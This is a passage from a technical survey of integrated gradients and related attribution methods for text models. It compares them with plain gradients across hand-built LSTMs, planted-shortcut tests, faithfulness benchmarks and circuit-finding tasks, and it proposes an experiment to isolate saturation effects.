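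With the mask baseline, the sequential method beat ordinary integrated gradients in 23 of the 27 comparisons. For BERT on SST-2, it raised comprehensiveness from 0.345 to 0.392. Its results also depend less on the choice of baseline token, and for DistilBERT on SST-2 its comprehensiveness was 0.47 with either one.

The amount of computation grows with the length of the text, since every word needs its own path. Enguehard recommends fewer steps for long texts. Ten steps per word gave a comprehensiveness of 0.373 on BERT, still above the 0.351 that ordinary integrated gradients reached with the same amount of computation.

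Ablation gives the same word scores before rescaling with much less computation, because only one word at a time differs from the baseline. For an average SST-2 sentence of 25 words, the sequential method with 50 steps computes 1,250 gradients to approximate 25 differences that ablation finds exactly with 26 runs of the model. Rescaling within the sentence does not change the ranking of the words. Enguehard states that completeness holds for each word separately but does not include ablation in his comparison.

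Because of this equivalence, moving one word at a time avoids all three problems with the ordinary path. When only one word moves, a flat stretch of the path cannot shift credit to another. The other words stay in place, so the sentence is never empty, and the scores can be computed by ablation, which has no integration error. But like ablation, the method can give redundant words a score of zero.

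The sequential method's scores also no longer divide up a single total. On SST-2, their sum missed the difference in the model's output between the sentence and an all-mask baseline by 4.82 on average, compared with 0.304 for ordinary integrated gradients. The method therefore no longer divides credit jointly among the words, which was the main reason to integrate when many words change at once.

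### Giving some gradients more weight

Other variants still move all the words along the path together but change which gradients count. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) addresses flat stretches of the path in image classifiers by concentrating on the part where the logit changes fastest. Unlike Split IG, it does not use a single cut-off.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages the scores over many baselines, all of them points on the original path. A baseline at position t uses only the gradients from t to 1, so the gradient at α counts only for baselines that lie before it. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average is

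scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ α × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The extra factor α suppresses gradients near the original baseline. If those gradients grow as 1/α, the factor cancels the growth exactly. But it also gives more weight to gradients from a flat stretch at the end of the path. The scores now sum to the target's value at the input minus its average value along the path.

Another way to keep more of the path out of flat regions is to bend it. Zhuo and Ge construct both the path and the baseline from the model's gradients. They illustrate this with the maximum of two inputs, where the straight line gives the smaller input no credit and their path gives it some. Part of that improvement comes from the new baseline, (0, 1), rather than the path. For text, nothing keeps a path that follows gradients near real words.

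*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compares several ways to extend integrated gradients to a model's internal activations. One of them, conductance, still moves the input from baseline to text, but counts only the part of the gradient that passes through the chosen component. Another moves the internal activation between two values instead, which avoids giving the model inputs partway between the baseline and real words. The intermediate activations may still be unlike any that real text produces, and because this method scores internal components, it does not by itself yield scores for words.

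With a zero baseline, remedies for flat stretches conflict with remedies for the distorted start. Normalization can make the target rise almost entirely near zero, so a method that gives more weight to the steep part of the path emphasizes the gradients that Liu and colleagues distrust. Using other real words as the baseline should reduce this conflict. When Janiak and colleagues moved an internal vector from one real prompt to another, the output often stayed flat near both ends and changed abruptly in between. On such a path, the steep part is away from the baseline, and weighting gradients by how fast the target changes would suppress both flat ends.

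## Tests of integrated gradients against plain gradients on text

Integrated gradients can credit tokens that plain gradients miss because of saturation, but on text it also includes gradients from points along its path that resemble no real sentence. Only experiments can show which effect is larger, and their results are mixed. The results seem to depend heavily on whether the test uses the sign of each score or only its size.

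### Networks built by hand

Nobody knows for certain which words a trained model relied on, so a surprising attribution could be either an error or a discovery. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by choosing every weight of four small LSTMs by hand. The networks solve three tasks perfectly:

- Counting: decide whether a string of a's and b's has more a's than b's.
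- Subsequences: decide whether a string contains an a with a b anywhere after it, or the same for b and c, c and d, or d and c.
- Brackets: given the start of a string of nested brackets, name the closing bracket that must come next.

The subsequence task uses two networks. One keeps counters of the letters it has read, and the other imitates a finite-state machine, which stores only its current state and the latest letter.

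Hao varied saturation in the counter network with a setting, u. Each time the network counts a letter, it adds tanh(u) to a counter. As a function of the letter's input value x, which is 1, this step is tanh(ux), and its slope at x = 1 is u(1 − tanh²(u)). The slope falls from 0.42 at u = 1 to 0.0000036 at u = 8, even though the step grows from 0.76 to almost exactly 1.

At u = 8, gradient × input gave every letter of the string "accb" a score of nearly zero, even though the network's answer depends on the a and the b. Integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores at u = 64. The average slope of tanh(ux) between x = 0 and x = 1 is tanh(u), so integration recovers the function's full change over that range. This is direct evidence that saturation can make gradient × input fail on a sequence of tokens and that integration can help.

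Integrated gradients were not entirely reliable. Hao found that they produced visibly different scores at u = 8, 16 and 64, although the counting steps in these networks differ by less than 0.001. Numerical approximation may be part of the reason. At u = 64, nearly all of the rise in tanh(ux) happens before α = 0.04, and a sum with 50 evenly spaced steps would recover only 37% of that rise.

Integrated gradients failed on the bracket network, which multiplies its input by a very large number before applying tanh. Like the other gradient methods, it gave every bracket a score of zero. If the target differs between the baseline and the input, an exact integral could not give all zeros, because the scores must sum to that difference. The steep part of the path was probably so short that every sampled point missed it.

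None of the five methods Hao tested gave the expected scores on all the tasks. On the finite-state network, gradient × input credited only the last letter, while the scores from integrated gradients followed no obvious pattern. Ablation also worked poorly there, because replacing a letter with zeros sends the network back to its starting state. Layer-wise relevance propagation identified the matching bracket but missed the first letter of each subsequence in the counter network.

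Hao also deleted letters from 100 random strings, each time removing the letter with the highest score and then recomputing the scores, until none of the four subsequences remained. The table shows the average share of a string that had to be deleted.

| Order of deletion | Counter network | Finite-state network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
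| Ablation | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Random | 96.1% | 96.1% |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible order on the counter network, and redundancy is a more likely explanation than saturation. In "aacb", either a is enough to form the subsequence with b, so ablation and gradient × input both gave the a's a score of zero. Saturation is unlikely to be the main reason because the test used u = 0.7, where the slope of a counting step still predicts about 74% of the step.

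### Planted shortcuts

Planting a cue in the training data is another way to get a known answer. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings and colleagues (2022) inserted artificial tokens that revealed the label, trained BERT and LSTM classifiers on the altered texts, and checked whether attributions ranked those tokens highest. Some popular methods did poorly even when the cue was simple. The length of the plain gradient, which many researchers had considered too simple, worked remarkably well for BERT.

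That result is evidence against saturation being common in those BERT classifiers, because a saturated token has a small gradient and would have ranked low. But a model may process ordinary evidence, such as the word "charming", quite differently from an artificial token that always reveals the label. For ordinary text, researchers have to judge attributions by what happens when they remove tokens.

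### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two common faithfulness tests remove tokens in order of their scores. Comprehensiveness starts with the highest-scoring token, and sufficiency starts with the lowest. In the version that Edin and colleagues use, both average the change in the output over every stage of removal:

comprehensiveness = (1/N) × Σᵢ [F(x) − F(x without the i highest-scoring tokens)] / F(x)

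sufficiency = (1/N) × Σᵢ [F(x) − F(x without the i lowest-scoring tokens)] / F(x)

Here N is the number of tokens and i runs from 1 to N. A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, because removing the top-ranked tokens immediately lowers the output, and low sufficiency, because removing the bottom-ranked tokens changes it little.

In the toy classifier, the total for "dull but charming" is 2.0. Removing "charming", then "but", then "dull" leaves the total 3.5, 3.7 and 1.7 below its original value, so comprehensiveness is 8.9/6 = 1.48. Removing the words in the opposite order leaves the total 2.0 above, 1.8 above and 1.7 below its original value, so sufficiency is −2.1/6 = −0.35.

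Reversing a token ranking swaps its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. A random ranking has the same expected score on both, so a method that scores lower on comprehensiveness than on sufficiency ranks tokens worse than chance.

### Tests that ignore the sign

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on six current models with 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA consists of story passages whose last word is hard to guess without the wider context. IWSLT2017 consists of German sentences followed by English translations, and the model had to predict the last token of the translation.

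They replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how much the log-probability of the correct token fell. The table combines the three drops into an index, where a more negative value is better. The standard errors are 0.01 to 0.02.

| Model | LAMBADA, integrated gradients | LAMBADA, gradient × input | IWSLT2017, integrated gradients | IWSLT2017, gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
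| Llama 3.2 1B | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.69 | −1.12 | −0.61 | −0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.36 | −1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.12 | −1.11 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.69 | −1.56 | −0.87 | −1.36 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.34 | −1.17 |

Integrated gradients did clearly better than gradient × input in one of the twelve comparisons and clearly worse in six. In the other five, the two methods' scores were within 0.01 of each other. A tie is a poor result for integrated gradients because it took 20 times as many gradient computations.

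These results depend heavily on how tokens are removed. When Liu and colleagues replaced tokens with padding instead of zeros, the one win for integrated gradients, on Gemma 3 4B and IWSLT2017, became a tie, with a score of −0.42 against −0.43 for gradient × input. Its worst loss, on Gemma 3 1B and LAMBADA, also became a tie, at −0.81 against −0.80. Integrated gradients did clearly worse in all four comparisons on Llama models, and the other eight comparisons were ties.

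The losses on Llama are consistent with the distortion that the same researchers found near the zero baseline, where the first tokens of a Llama prompt get very large gradients. But the test also departs from the usual form of both methods because it scores each token by the length of its vector of products. This length is never negative, so a token that lowers the target can rank as high as one that raises it. The lengths also do not add up to the change in the target, as complete scores would, so the test does not evaluate the scores that motivate integrated gradients.

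The targets also differ, because the attributions explain the correct token's logit while the test measures its log-probability. An input token that raises every logit equally could get a high score even though removing it would not change the log-probability.

The length of the plain gradient, not multiplied by the embedding, beat integrated gradients in seven of the twelve comparisons with zero vectors. The two methods therefore seem fairly evenly matched when the sign is discarded, which is consistent with the results on planted shortcuts.

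### Tests that keep the sign

The results look better for integrated gradients in tests by Edin and colleagues, which cover seven models and six datasets. The tasks are answering yes/no questions, checking facts, judging sentiment and detecting hate speech. Edin and colleagues removed tokens by replacing them with a space. The table shows the results for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles. GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) is their own method and needs only one modified backward pass.

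| Model | Comprehensiveness: gradient × input | Integrated gradients | GIM | Sufficiency: gradient × input | Integrated gradients | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
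| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.23 |

Integrated gradients had higher comprehensiveness than gradient × input in 26 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, the same in 3 and lower in 13. Its sufficiency was lower, which is better, in 34. The result depends strongly on the model. Integrated gradients had higher comprehensiveness than gradient × input on all six datasets for both Gemma models, but lower on all six for Qwen2.5 1.5B, where its score was close to zero on five. GIM and AttnLRP, the version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, usually did better than both methods.

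Oddly, removing the tokens that gradient × input ranks lowest on Gemma 2 2B changes the output far more than removing those it ranks highest. Multiplying every token's score by −1 would swap the two results, giving a comprehensiveness of 0.60 and a sufficiency of 0.09, both better than those of integrated gradients. The same reversal would improve gradient × input in 38 of the 42 combinations, and in 33 its comprehensiveness would exceed that of integrated gradients.

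Saturation does not easily explain a reversed ranking, because it shrinks the scores of important tokens towards zero, which should move them towards the middle of the ranking, not to the bottom. Normalization can reverse a score. In the earlier example, a word supplied the whole target but scored −0.075 because lengthening its embedding turned the running vector the wrong way.

More evidence comes from testing the three parts of GIM separately. It holds the normalizer fixed, flattens the attention weights in the backward pass, and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, so that credit does not count twice. Edin and colleagues added each change by itself to the plain gradient method. The results for BoolQ are:

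| Change to the backward pass | Gemma 2 2B, comprehensiveness | Gemma 2 2B, sufficiency | Llama 3.2 1B, comprehensiveness | Llama 3.2 1B, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Normalizer fixed | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Products halved | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Attention flattened | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| All three (GIM) | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

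Of the changes, flattening addresses saturated attention most directly, because it increases the slope of a softmax that has almost reached 1. By itself, it barely helped on Gemma 2 2B. Removing it from the full method lowered comprehensiveness only from 0.59 to 0.53 on Gemma and from 0.69 to 0.68 on Llama, whereas removing the halving lowered it to 0.09 on Gemma and 0.45 on Llama.

Double counting and normalization therefore seem to matter more here than saturated attention. Integrated gradients also avoids double counting. In the earlier example where a query of 4x is multiplied by a key of 5x, gradient × input gives x twice the true effect of 180, while integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives 180. The lead of integrated gradients on the Gemma models could come from avoiding double counting and have little to do with saturation.

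### The same methods inside the model

A benchmark for locating circuits, the internal connections responsible for a behaviour, allows a more direct comparison of signed and unsigned scores. Its tasks include completing a sentence with the right name, arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions. Researchers score the connections, keep only the top-scoring ones, and measure how much of the model's performance remains. The target is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, and the baseline is another real prompt.

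Edin and colleagues report results for eleven combinations of model and task. When the ranking kept the sign, integrating over the input raised the average score from 0.93 for the plain gradient to 1.56 and improved all eleven results. GIM reached 2.13.

A second measure ranks connections by the absolute size of their scores and records how far the reduced model's performance is from the full model's, so lower is better. The averages were nearly equal, at 0.08 for the plain gradient and 0.07 for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients did better in four combinations, the same in four and worse in three.

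Edin and colleagues object to the second measure because it penalizes a method for correctly finding connections that hurt performance. Even so, the contrast matches the results for input tokens. Integrated gradients seems to help most in distinguishing parts that raise the target from parts that lower it.

Correcting saturation should improve unsigned scores too, because a saturated token has a small gradient and ranks too low whether or not the test uses the sign. Integrated and plain gradients nearly tie in unsigned tests, which suggests that saturation is not the main reason for integrated gradients' gains in signed tests. This is not conclusive, because distortions along the integration path could cancel a real benefit from correcting saturation, especially with the zero baseline that Liu and colleagues used.

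### A practical test

Attributions can also be useful without a removal test. *GrAInS* uses them for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations as it generates text. The method finds the three tokens that most favour a desirable answer over an undesirable one, and the three that most favour the undesirable one. It replaces each group with a baseline, records how the activations change, and combines these changes over 50 examples into steering vectors.

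The researchers tried several ways to select the tokens on Llama 3.1 8B and measured accuracy on three benchmarks, for truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a given text.

| How the tokens were selected | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 50.08% |
| At random | 52.81% |
| Plain gradient | 55.36% |
| SmoothGrad | 58.17% |
| Integrated gradients | 59.75% |

This result is evidence for integrated gradients, especially since the method used only five steps. The paper gives saturation as a reason for choosing the method, since gradients can shrink when a model is confident. But it takes gradients of the difference between two log-probabilities. If each answer is a single token, the output softmax cancels out of that difference, so confidence alone does not shrink the gradient.

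SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, achieved 64% of integrated gradients' improvement over the plain gradient. If the noise was small enough to keep those copies near the input, this suggests that the plain gradient's problem is noise more than saturation. Integrated gradients also multiplies by the embedding's difference from the baseline, which the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do not. Adding gradient × input to the comparison would show how much of the remaining gain comes from that multiplication.

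### How much text each method keeps

Some faithfulness tests use the scores, not just their order. In one family of these tests, a score between 0 and 1 sets the probability of keeping that token's embedding, and the test replaces the rest with zeros. This is meant to avoid a sharp cut-off between important and unimportant tokens. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this approach is seriously flawed because a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text.

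On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, integrated gradients kept 18 words on average, gradient × input 19, and random scores 80. In the version of the test where the output should be preserved, random scores got the highest result, 0.132, compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients and 0.086 for gradient × input, because they left more of the review in place.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power α (unrelated to the position on the path), chosen so that the average score equals a set value π:

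(1/N) × Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Suppose two tokens have scores of 0.9 and 0.1, so the test keeps half of them on average. To keep three quarters, α must be about 0.27, which changes the scores to 0.97 and 0.54, an average of about 0.75. The test then keeps the same expected amount of text for every method, and only the choice of tokens differs.

A program can find the right power by trial and error. Huang and Chan repeated the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95.

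With this correction, integrated gradients and gradient × input scored almost the same on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. When high-scoring tokens were kept, both methods averaged 0.504 over five datasets on one model, while integrated gradients averaged 0.458 and gradient × input 0.467 on the other. When high-scoring tokens were removed, integrated gradients averaged 0.864 and gradient × input 0.878 on one model, and 0.499 and 0.493 on the other. Random scores also averaged 0.499 in that last test, so it provided no evidence that either method found the important tokens.

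A probability cannot be negative, so this test cannot use the sign of a score. Its near-tie fits the pattern in the other unsigned tests. However, integrated gradients used only 16 steps, and more might have changed its scores.

### Text unlike any in training

All these tests except Hao's share a weakness because removing tokens produces text the model never learned to handle. Comprehensiveness averages over every stage of removal, and in half of the stages spaces have replaced most of the original tokens. If a long BoolQ prompt is reduced to a thousand spaces and a few scattered words, the model's response is weak evidence of why it answered the original question as it did.

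Hao's strings don't have this problem because deleting a letter always leaves another valid string. Huang and Chan keep tokens at random, which removes the sharp cut-off but, as they acknowledge, still puts zero vectors in the middle of sentences.

The choice of replacement can also favour one method. A test that replaces tokens with zeros suits attributions with a zero baseline, because both compare the input with zeros. A fair test would use the same replacement to compute the attributions and to remove tokens, then repeat both steps with a different replacement.

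Redundant words also affect the results. A method gets credit for them only once it has ranked all of them highly. Integrated gradients often splits attribution between redundant words, so it could outperform plain gradients on such a test even if no word is saturated by itself.

### Sorting prompts by saturation

None of the comparisons on trained models measures which tokens are saturated. Each reports an average over all its examples, which can't show whether saturation caused a gain or loss for integrated gradients. A better test would measure saturation first and then check whether the advantage of integrated gradients grows with it.

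Such a test could start by counting saturated tokens as proposed earlier, ablating each token by replacing it with another real word. The target throughout would be the logit difference between the model's answer and a chosen alternative. A token would count as saturated if its gradient, even in the most favourable direction, could account for less than a tenth of its ablation effect.

The next step is to sort the prompts by the share of the total ablation effect that comes from saturated tokens. One group might have a share below 10% and another above 50%. The two groups should be similar in prompt length and in the model's confidence in the answer, since either could affect the methods' results for reasons unrelated to saturation.

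Judging the methods by the same ablations used to sort the tokens would be circular. The sorting selects tokens with a large ablation effect and a small gradient, so gradient × input is bound to underestimate those effects. The researcher should instead choose a second set of replacement words, use them as the baseline for both methods, and replace 200 random groups of tokens in each prompt. An attribution is good if the summed scores of a group predict how much the target changes when that group is replaced. This test uses the sign and size of the scores as well as their order.

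Two further methods would help to separate the causes. One averages gradients only over the last tenth of the path, which should reduce noise but leave saturation in place. The other uses gradient × input with the normalizer held fixed. The expected results are:

| Main cause of the advantage of integrated gradients | Where the advantage should appear | What else should help |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Mostly in prompts with many saturated tokens | Neither of the two further methods |
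| Noise | In both groups | Averaging over the last tenth of the path |
| Normalization | In both groups | Holding the normalizer fixed |

Redundant tokens need their own check because the sorting misses tokens that matter only jointly. The researcher could report results separately for prompts where replacing two tokens together changes the target much more than expected from replacing each one alone.

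With prompts of 100 tokens and 500 steps for integrated gradients, each prompt would take about 1,000 runs of the model, most of them with a backward pass. That is feasible for a model with 8 billion parameters. The test could also be repeated on a small hand-built transformer, where saturation can be changed directly, as Hao did with u. If the advantage of integrated gradients grew with saturation in both the trained and the hand-built model, that would be good evidence that the method fixes the problem it was designed for.
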